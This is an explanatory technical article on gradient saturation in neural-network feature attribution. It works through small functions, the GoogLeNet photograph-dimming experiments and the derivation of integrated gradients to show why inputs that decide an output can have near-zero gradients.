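# Gradient saturation: why inputs that decide a network's output can have near-zero gradients

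## What an input gradient measures and what saturation means

A neural network takes numbers as input and returns one or more scores. An image classifier takes the brightness values of a photograph's pixels and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "greyhound" or "fireboat". A language model takes a text, encoded as numbers, and returns a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An attribution gives each input, such as a pixel or word, a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. A common method that takes little computation is to calculate the slope of the score with respect to each input and treat a steep slope as a sign of importance. Gradient saturation makes this method unreliable. Once the score has levelled off, small changes to the input barely change it, so an input that produced the score can have a slope of almost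 zero.

The inputs are x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and S(x) is the chosen score. The partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which S changes for a tiny change in xᵢ, with every other input held fixed. The input gradient is the vector of all n partial derivatives, taken at the actual input. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, computes the whole vector in a single backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are.

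### Why a slope became an importance score

The idea of using gradients to measure a feature's importance comes from linear models. If S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the coefficient wᵢ, whatever the input. Practitioners regularly inspect these coefficients to see which features matter to a model. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) calls gradients the natural analogue of these coefficients for deep networks.

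*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had already turned the gradient into a general explanation method. For a two-class model, its "explanation vector" is the gradient of the predicted class probability at the case being explained. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which a small increase in that feature would move the prediction, and the absolute value gives the strength. The method explains each case separately, whereas feature-selection methods gave one ranking for a whole data set. In the paper's iris example, petal size is the main feature separating *Iris versicolor* from two other species. A single ranking would hide the fact that setosa flowers differ from versicolor by having smaller petals, and virginica flowers by having larger ones.

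Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to large image classifiers, and they argued for it explicitly by way of the linear case. Suppose the score for a class were a weighted sum of pixel values. Then the size of a pixel's weight would define its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but near any particular image I₀ a weighted sum can approximate it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion):

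S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

So they took the absolute values of w and displayed the largest of the three colour values at each pixel as a "saliency map". They also interpreted a large derivative as the sign of a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot. They wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent the pixels did. A simple object-localisation procedure that started from these maps had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had received no information about where objects were during training. Gradient maps therefore contain real information about images, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes the plain gradient as a reasonable starting point.

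In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so one coefficient describes the effect of both changing a pixel slightly and removing it. The Taylor expansion supports only the claim about slight changes, because its linear approximation holds only near the input.

### Gradient, directional slope and finite change

People mean at least three different quantities when they speak of the effect of an input, and they are easy to swap by accident.

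The gradient at a point has already come up: one slope per input, each for a vanishingly small step.

The slope in one direction is a single number, the rate at which the score changes as the input moves along a line. One such line is the series of images that runs from black to the actual photograph as the brightness rises. The slope equals the sum of the partial derivatives, each multiplied by the amount its input moves. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the score can be flat along a line even when its gradient is not small. For example, S = x₁ − x₂ has gradient (1, −1) at the point (2, 2), but raising both inputs by the same amount leaves S unchanged.

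The finite change is the difference in the score when a feature is removed. Researchers measure it by ablation, removing or replacing the feature and running the network again. Since a network needs a number in every input slot, removing a feature requires a baseline, a comparison input that represents absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, relate this to how people ordinarily think about causes. When people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare with the case in which it was absent. For object recognition, the paper uses a black image as the baseline.

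For f(x) = 3x, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 3. The slope along the line from the baseline to the input, counting the whole distance from 0 to 2 as one unit, is 3 × 2 = 6. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, also a change of 6. Any one of these numbers, together with the distance to the baseline, determines the other two.

They differ when f is curved. A standard example is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is steepest at z = 0 and falls toward 0 on both sides.

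| Quantity | f(x) = 3x at x = 2 | Sigmoid at z = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the point | 3 | 0.0025 |
| Slope along the line from 0 to the input | 6 | 0.015 |
| Finite change when the input goes to 0 | 6 | 0.498 |

Increasing z from 0 to 6 raises the sigmoid from 0.5 to nearly 1. Multiplying the slope at z = 6 by that change in z gives about a thirtieth of the rise.

The middle row of the table is also the simplest case of a method called gradient × input: multiply each input's gradient by its value or, more generally, by its difference from a baseline. As Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out, the plain version implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, and amounts to a first-order estimate of the change from there. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based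 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an identity that makes clear when the estimate fails. Ablating one feature to zero changes the output by exactly

xᵢ × (the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ as that feature runs from 0 to its actual value).

Gradient × input has the same form, but uses the slope at the endpoint instead of the average slope. The two are equal when the slope is constant, but when the function rises early and then levels off, the slope at the endpoint is near zero and much smaller than the average.

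Leaving out the multiplication by the input is a separate mistake, and it can mislead even when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. By gradient, x₂ is almost ten times as important. By contribution to the final $115,000, x₁ accounts for $105,000 and x₂ for $10,000 (the paper misprints this as $1,000, though its total is right). Both rankings are valid, since the gradient helps in choosing where to invest the next dollar, while gradient × input explains how much each investment contributed to the total. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and note that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear.

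Multiplying by the input repairs this problem of units. It does nothing for saturation, since zero times any input is still zero.

Ablation often serves as the benchmark for other methods, but it has its own problems. It requires a separate run of the network for every feature, and Ancona and colleagues mention published variants that can take hours for a single image. The result also depends on how much the researcher removes at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches, the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that ablating features one at a time can also miss saturated inputs, because a second input may be enough to keep the output high on its own.

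### Saturation in a unit and in a network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values from the layer below and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the sigmoid. The tanh function has the same S shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive z and exactly 0 for negative z.

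A unit is saturated when its input falls where its activation function is flat or nearly flat. A sigmoid or tanh unit saturates when its input is far from zero in either direction, where the slope is tiny but never exactly zero (tanh at z = 3 has a slope of about 0.01). A ReLU saturates when its input is below zero, where the slope is exactly zero. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, but multiplying it by a negative weight turns its minimum of zero into a maximum.

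Most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logits can be any real numbers, and softmax takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. When one class is far ahead, its probability is just under 1 and barely responds to further changes, much like a saturated sigmoid. It therefore matters whether a researcher differentiates the probability or the logit. Baehrens and colleagues used probabilities, while Simonyan and colleagues used logits. When generating images to maximise a class, Simonyan and colleagues explained that they avoided probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

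By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the routes through the network that connect the two. Each route contributes the product of the weights and unit slopes along it. A unit with a slope of 0.0025 makes that product 400 times smaller than a slope of 1 would, and a ReLU with a negative input makes it zero. An input can therefore keep a sizable gradient through other routes while many units are saturated, but it can lose that gradient if the saturated units are on the routes that contributed most to it.

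A whole network is saturated when its output has levelled off. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues define this as the prediction function flattening in the vicinity of the input, so that its gradient there is tiny. They stress that this can happen to entire networks as well as individual neurons, and that an important input feature can then have a tiny gradient. A pixel with no influence on the score anywhere also has a gradient of zero, but that is not saturation. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the network's output at the input with its output at a baseline some distance away, because the gradient alone looks the same in both. When a method gives a score near zero to a feature with a large true effect, the result is a false negative.

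### Vanishing gradients in training

The vanishing gradient problem also involves small gradients, but it concerns training, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights using the gradient of the error with respect to those weights. In a deep network, this gradient is a product of many factors. If most of them are below 1, the gradient shrinks exponentially as it is passed back through the layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

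Saturation at explanation time involves the same chain rule as vanishing gradients during training, and often the same flat curves, but the derivative is with respect to the input, and the trained weights stay fixed. Vanishing gradients tend to produce a bad model, which people notice, whereas a saturated explanation can come from an excellent model, so good performance doesn't rule it out.

A network can be accurate and still saturated, as Sundararajan and colleagues report for the image classifier they studied. They note that flat gradients might be expected to prevent a network from learning well, but hypothesize that the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned those features adequately, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. If they are right, saturation at the input is partly a by-product of successful training, and remedies for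 vanishing gradients during training do not guarantee that it won't occur.

### A correct zero, wrongly read

If the derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is zero, a sufficiently small change to that pixel will leave the score almost unchanged. The gradient is correct about this, but the pixel may still have mattered to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. The gradient indicates what would make the image more or less a car, while the person looking at the heatmap usually wants to know what makes it a car.

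The same confusion can also make an input look like evidence for the output when it isn't. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) shows a correctly classified photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A gradient heatmap can mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing their pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and so probably raise the score.

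Baehrens and colleagues, who proposed the method, discuss what to do when the derivative is zero. Their example has three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other, so only the horizontal coordinate decides the class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, where the explanation vector is zero in both coordinates. They suggest using the second derivatives, which identify the horizontal coordinate as relevant but don't indicate a direction, left or right. This works at a peak because the function curves there. On a plateau the second derivatives are also zero, and they acknowledge that their approach then gives no meaningful explanation.

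On a plateau, the gradient is near zero because it compares the input only with nearby points, where the output is almost the same. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the developers of integrated gradients on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes the ordinary gradient as a comparison with a baseline that is "too close" to the input, only a slight perturbation of it. Sundararajan and colleagues had already stated the corresponding requirement as an axiom called sensitivity. It says that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom whenever the function changes between the baseline and the input but is flat at the input. Integrated gradients satisfies it by adding up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the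 input.

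## Three small functions whose gradient is zero where the input decides the output

Three functions, each small enough to work out by hand, show how an input can decide the output and still have a gradient of zero or almost zero. Every input has a baseline of 0, so removing an input means setting it to 0, and the effect of removing it is how much the output falls.

### A sigmoid with a large weight

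Take f(x) = σ(10x) at x = 1. The unit multiplies its input by a weight of 10 before applying the sigmoid, so its output is

f(1) = σ(10) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995.

The slope of a sigmoid at z is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), and by the chain rule the weight multiplies it:

f′(1) = 10 × 0.99995 × 0.0000454 ≈ 0.00045.

Because x is 1, gradient × input is also 0.00045. Setting x to 0 gives σ(0) = 0.5, so the output falls by about 0.5, roughly 1,100 times the gradient × input value. Nearly all of the rise happens by x = 0.5, where the output has reached 0.993 and the slope has dropped to 0.066, from 2.5 at x = 0.

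A larger weight has two opposite effects on the gradient. It multiplies the slope, but it also pushes the unit further out along the curve, where the slope shrinks exponentially. With a general weight k in place of 10, the figures at x = 1 are:

| Weight k | Gradient | Effect of removing x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |
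| 20 | 0.00000004 | 0.5 |

Beyond a weight of about 1.5, the gradient for x falls while the effect of removing x keeps rising. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) raised this as a problem for recurrent networks, whose gates use sigmoid and tanh units. Very high or low inputs to those units can be very significant and still have gradients near zero.

### A capped ReLU and the sensitivity axiom

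A sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function whose slope is, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and evaluate it at x = 2:

| x | 1 − x | ReLU(1 − x) | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(x, 1). At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1, where its slope is 0, so the chain rule gives F′(2) = (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0. Gradient × input is therefore also 0, even though setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

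A hidden unit can also decide the output while the gradient with respect to it is zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example in which a hidden unit computes y = 2x from the input x = 1, and the network outputs min(y, 1). (The paper prints max(y, 1), but that function isn't flat at y = 2.) The output depends on x only through y, but its slope with respect to y is 0 at this input, so the slope multiplied by y's value is also 0.

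Sundararajan and colleagues used F to show that gradients violate the sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to have a non-zero attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. Changing x, the only feature, from the baseline 0 to the input 2 changes the prediction from 0 to 1, but the gradient gives x an attribution of 0. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) repeat the example in *Integrated Decision Gradients* to motivate their own method, but they incorrectly state that integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 2, when it gives 1, the same as the change in F.

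A companion axiom requires a variable's attribution to be zero if the function does not depend on that variable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that the gradient satisfies this axiom. A non-zero gradient therefore shows that the function uses an input, but a zero gradient does not show whether it does. Another remark in the survey implies that raw gradients also satisfy the first axiom, but F is a counterexample.

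The sensitivity axiom requires only that the attribution not be zero. The sigmoid's attribution of 0.00045 satisfies it, even though removing x changes the output by over a thousand times as much. Completeness is stricter because it requires attributions to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 0.49995 for the sigmoid.

### Two inputs, each enough on its own

Shrikumar and colleagues open their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT with a network that has two inputs and one ReLU:

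h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

This computes y = min(i₁ + i₂, 1), the sum of the inputs capped at 1. With each input either off (0) or on (1), it behaves as a logical OR:

| i₁ | i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so its slope is 0 and the gradient with respect to i₁ is (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0. The gradient with respect to i₂ is 0 for the same reason. But removing either input alone now leaves y at 1, and y falls to 0 only when both are removed.

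| | σ(10x) at x = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | min(i₁ + i₂, 1) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00045 | 0 | 0 for each |
| Gradient × input | 0.00045 | 0 | 0 for each |
| Effect of removing one input | 0.49995 | 1 | 0 for either |
| Effect of removing all inputs | 0.49995 | 1 | 1 |

The capped ReLU and the capped sum both cap a value of 2 at 1, and both have zero gradient because 2 is past the cap. In the capped ReLU, as in the sigmoid, a single strong input saturates the function, so ablating that input reveals its effect. In the capped sum, the value is the total of two inputs, either of which is enough to reach the cap, so ablating only one leaves the output at 1.

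Redundancy can lower an input's score even under a method that handles saturation. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues work through σ(x₁ + x₂) with baselines of 0. When x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, their method attributes 0.5 to x₁, the output's entire rise above its baseline. When x₂ is also 100, each input gets 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. With ten such inputs, the same 0.5 would be split into 0.05 each. To avoid this, they suggest scoring contributions to the sum before the sigmoid, where x₁ gets 100 whether x₂ is 0 or 100.

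### Why deconvnets and guided backpropagation also give zero

Some attribution methods send a signal backward through the network as backpropagation does, but with a different rule at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation sets the signal to zero at any ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, ignores that input and sets the signal to zero when the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation sets it to zero in either case.

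The deconvnet rule also gives the inputs of the capped sum a signal of zero. It ignores whether a ReLU was off on the forward pass, but it blocks negative signals on the backward pass. The signal starts as 1 at y and, because y = 1 − h, is −1 when it reaches the ReLU, so the rule sets it to zero.

| Method | Signal reaching the ReLU | Forward input to the ReLU | Signal leaving the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
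| Gradient | −1 | −1 | 0, because the forward input is negative |
| Deconvnet | −1 | −1 | 0, because the signal is negative |
| Guided backpropagation | −1 | −1 | 0, for both reasons |

Building a cap this way produces the minus sign because the negative weight that turns the ReLU's minimum into a maximum also makes the backward signal negative.

Deconvnets and guided backpropagation can also give a score of zero to inputs whose plain gradient is nonzero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, and setting x₂ to 0 would raise it to 2. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −1, which matches this change. Both methods give x₂ a score of zero at all values of x₁ and x₂, because the signal propagated back to its ReLU is never positive.

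Both methods give a different answer when the capped ReLU is written as x − ReLU(x − 1). This is the same function for every x, and its gradient at x = 2 is still 1 − 1 = 0. But they block the −1 at the ReLU, while a signal of 1 goes straight to x, so x gets a score of 1 instead of 0. This score happens to match the effect of removing x, but it depends on how the function is written. The methods therefore violate another axiom from the 2017 paper, implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for networks that compute the same function.

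### Removing one input at a time

In the capped sum, single-input ablation and the gradient give zero to both inputs. A researcher who used one to check the other could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters in an image classifier called GoogLeNet, where a filter is a group of hidden units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For 100 photographs, they took the ten filters that scored highest on their own path-based measure and ablated each one separately. Gradient × activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the ablation effects, compared with 0.79 for their own measure. They attribute the difference to the test itself, because removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient with a larger step. Judging by the small functions, a correlation that high is also evidence against there being filters that saturate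 the score on their own, since ablating one of those would have a large effect while its gradient stayed small. It isn't evidence for or against redundant filters, because their gradients and ablation effects are both near zero.

Removing inputs one after another reveals their joint effect, but assigns all of it to the last input removed. Removing i₁ and then i₂ gives effects of 0 and 1, and the reverse order gives the 1 to i₁. Averaging over all orders gives each input ½, its Shapley value from game theory. Computing exact averages quickly becomes impractical, because n inputs have n! orders and 2ⁿ subsets. Testing only pairs or triples can miss the effect, because a capped sum of ten inputs, all at 1, stays at 1 until all ten are removed.

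The effects of ablating inputs one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of ablating them together. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects total 2, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Single ablations therefore overcount inputs that are each necessary, as in this example, and undercount inputs that are each sufficient.

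This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to sort lists of numbers, and identified attention heads that ranked much lower by ablation than by gradient. On average, removing one of these heads lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and removing a network's whole group lowered it by 43.8. By Ye's counts, each network had about 3.5 such heads, so the individual drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop is about four times that. Ye gives the ratio as 14, but that compares the whole group with one average head. The joint drop ranged from 10 points in one network to 73 in another. The experiment is evidence only about ablation, because Ye's gradients are with respect to weights and are high for these heads.

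*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a larger contrast for a single feature, the distinction between function words (such as "the") and content words. Ablating one unit that carries the distinction changes the next-token prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the feature from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit that carries it, raises the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The same problem occurs in teams of language-model agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams in which every agent has an identical clone. Scores based on leaving out one agent collapse, because the clone still does the missing agent's work.

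### Is "neither input matters" a fair answer?

One could argue that zero is the right score for i₁ in the capped sum, because removing i₁ would not change y while i₂ is still 1. A score of ½ would mislead an engineer who has two redundant sensors and wants to know whether she can do without one of them.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. For example, two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, an effect depends on a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so the breakage depends on neither throw. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research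 assumes this account and therefore misses some causes.

Lewis, as Mueller notes, thought such dependence was sufficient but not necessary for causation, and extended his account to causes that act through a chain of dependencies. The extension still doesn't make i₁ a cause in the capped sum. Removing i₁ changes the value entering the ReLU from −1 to 0, but h is 0 either way, so the chain breaks at the same unit that makes the gradient zero.

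"Neither matters" is misleading because people read attributions as a list of what produced the output. Each entry is true taken alone, but readers will naturally conclude that the inputs had nothing to do with the output, which is false because y is 0 when both are removed.

A baseline makes the difference between the two questions explicit. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes ½ to each input, while from (1, 0), where x₁ is already on, it attributes everything to x₂. They consider each answer valid for its own comparison. The same holds for the capped sum. From (0, 1), where i₂ is already on, y does not change, so i₁ should score 0. From (0, 0), y rises by 1, and completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. Since the inputs are interchangeable, any method that treats them alike must give each ½. The sensitivity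 axiom doesn't apply to either comparison, because the predictions are equal in the first and two features differ in the second.

Attribution methods can divide the credit differently even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. They say that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

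The engineer's question justifies an ablation score of zero, but a zero gradient is not evidence that the network could have done without an input, even with all the others in place. Suppose both inputs to the capped sum are 0.6. Their total of 1.2 is past the cap, so both gradients are zero, yet removing either input lowers y from 1 to 0.6. The gradient of the capped ReLU is also zero, although it has no second input that could have made x unnecessary.

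## GoogLeNet on dimmed photographs and the origin of integrated gradients

The small functions prove that saturation can give a decisive input a near-zero gradient, but finding out how often trained networks saturate takes experiments. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues studied this question using GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, and its last step is a softmax.

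### The reflex camera

Their first example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. They took the gradient of that probability with respect to every colour value, added the absolute values of the three gradients at each pixel, and redrew the photograph with each pixel's brightness scaled by its total. Most of the brightest pixels were above the camera or to its left, although a viewer would expect them to be on the camera or a related object such as a lens cap.

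GoogLeNet might have used those areas in a way a human wouldn't guess, or the gradient might be a bad measure of what it used. To find out which, the researchers blacked out parts of the image above and to the left of the camera and ran the network again. The label stayed the same, and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the large gradients for the altered image still lay outside the camera. The researchers concluded that the gradient was a bad measure, and it often missed the relevant pixels in other photographs too.

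They removed whole areas at once, so the pixels within an area could not substitute for one another the way the two inputs to the capped sum do. But the camera stayed in the picture and could have substituted for the background, so the result shows that GoogLeNet did not need the background, which is slightly weaker than showing that it did not use it. Still, it is hard to believe that a patch of background alone could have produced a probability of 0.99 for "reflex camera".

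The same researchers' post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog uses a photograph of a fireboat to show how small gradients can be. GoogLeNet's probability for "fireboat" is 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value and adding the results gives 0.000046, about one part in 22,000 of the probability. The pixels that stood out in the gradient map were below a bridge and had no visible connection with the boat.

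### Thirty photographs from black to full brightness

Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed thirty randomly chosen ImageNet photographs to find out whether the output had levelled off. If x is the list of a photograph's pixel values, the dimmed photograph is αx, which is black at α = 0 and unchanged at α = 1. For each photograph, they plotted the probability of the class that GoogLeNet ranked first at full brightness against α.

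All thirty curves flattened as α increased, most of them by about α = 0.2. At that point, the brightest possible pixel has a value of 51 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For most of these photographs, GoogLeNet was therefore about as sure of its answer on a very dark version as on the original.

The fireboat's 0.000046 is the slope of its brightness curve at α = 1. A slope that small could come from large gradients that cancel each other out. For the camera photograph, the researchers also plotted the average absolute gradient against α. This average was much larger at low brightness and nearly zero at high brightness, so the gradients themselves had shrunk, at least in that photograph.

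The flattening began before the softmax. The curves for the logits, which are the softmax's inputs, also flattened, as did the probability curves for photographs whose final probability was well below 1. The researchers were surprised to find that the flattening began even before the logits, in the intermediate layers. They compared each intermediate layer's values on the dimmed image with its values on the original, using Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. All the curves flattened. In the deepest layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance was below 0.01 for every α above 0.6.

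That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a network made only of ReLUs, max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values) and weighted sums without constant terms, multiplying the input by α multiplies every value inside the network by α. The cosine distance would then be 0 at every brightness above black, even though the logits would rise in a straight line and never saturate. GoogLeNet differs from such a network in that its logits and Euclidean distances flatten, so the constant terms, or other steps that don't scale with the input, must be part of the cause.

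The flat region can be much smaller than it was for these photographs. The 2016 paper also covers a network that screens for new drugs by predicting whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Its input describes the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms with numbers, such as a 1 in the slot for an atom's type and a 0 in the slots for other types. The researchers multiplied all these numbers by α for 25 active molecules. The predicted score was flat only for α between about 0.9 and 1. The actual molecule is at α = 1, so its input gradient is still a poor guide to how the score arose. The output of the paper's word-prediction network was also flat around α = 1.

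Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned those features well. This remains a hypothesis, because their experiments used fully trained networks and later work does not appear to have tested it directly. One could test it by repeating the brightness experiment on copies of a network saved at different points during training. Early copies should show less saturation if it comes from learning, whereas even an untrained copy should show it if it comes mainly from the architecture.

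The same shape has appeared in later networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), published in the online journal Distill, plots the output of Inception V4, a successor to GoogLeNet, for images between a baseline and the original. The output for the correct class rises at first and quickly flattens. There is less evidence about vision transformers. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) took 100 ImageNet photographs from a baseline to the original in 200 steps and averaged the outputs. The averaged curve starts flat, changes rapidly and then plateaus. They tested three vision transformers alongside convolutional networks like GoogLeNet, but the plot's caption doesn't identify the network, so the curve can't establish that either type has this shape. Repeating the thirty-photograph experiment on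 a named vision transformer would show whether that network does.

### Integrated gradients

The brightness curves suggested looking at the gradients of the darkened images. If most of the rise happens at low brightness, these should be more informative than the gradient of the original. In the camera photograph, the largest gradients at low α were on the camera, and the area above it gained importance only as α increased. In the fireboat photograph, the boat and its spout of water stood out at low α, and their surroundings at high α. The researchers had scaled each map separately; on a common scale, the maps at the highest α would have been nearly black.

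Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that GoogLeNet works like a procedure that first makes a prediction from distinctive features, then fine-tunes it with weaker patterns. They acknowledge that their method creates this sequence artificially. GoogLeNet processes each image in a single pass, so processing a dark image is not an early stage of processing a bright one. A more cautious interpretation is that the distinctive patterns are the ones GoogLeNet can still detect when the image is almost black.

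Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at all these brightness levels. Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, form a straight path from the baseline to the input. When the baseline is black, they are the dimmed photographs. The 2016 paper defined the method for any smooth path, and the Sundararajan and colleagues paper of 2017 made the straight path standard. The attribution of input i is

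IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the path. Integrated gradients is therefore gradient × input with the slope at the input replaced by the average slope along the path. The effect of ablating one feature also depends on an average slope, but only that feature changes during ablation, while all the features change together along the path used by integrated gradients.

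The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is the property called completeness. To derive it, write the output along the path as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)).

As α increases, input i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)].

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The 2017 paper requires F to be continuous, with partial derivatives that are continuous except on a negligible set of points. Networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet this condition, even though a ReLU has a kink at 0.

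For a photograph with a black baseline, g is the brightness curve, and integrated gradients divides its whole rise among the pixels. GoogLeNet gives a black image a probability of almost 0 for the relevant class, so the attributions for the fireboat add up to nearly 1 instead of 0.000046. Almost all of that total comes from the steep part of the curve. The sensitivity axiom also follows, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, every other feature has a factor of zero, and the one that differs receives the entire change in output.

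Because the attributions are in the same units as the score, researchers can use them to divide the score among parts of the input. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs −3%. If the score at the all-zero baseline is negligible, that leaves 57% for the atoms themselves. In a simpler version of the network, several carbon atoms received the same attribution, 0.0043, although some had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's single convolution layer, which made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

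### Two small functions and an algorithm

For the capped ReLU, F(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path is 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until 2α reaches the cap at α = ½, and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the change in x gives an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output, whereas gradient × input gave 0.

For the capped sum, min(i₁ + i₂, 1), take the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Both inputs equal α along the path, so their sum is 2α, which again reaches the cap at α = ½. Each partial derivative is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each input's attribution is 1 × ½ = ½, and the two add up to 1. The gradient and single-input ablation both gave 0 to each input. Integrated gradients avoids this because the sum is below the cap for the first half of the path, where a change in either input changes the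 output.

A deep network has no such formula to integrate by hand, and the standard algorithm replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, an average over evenly spaced points:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the m gradients and multiply entry i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they differ too much, increase m and start again.

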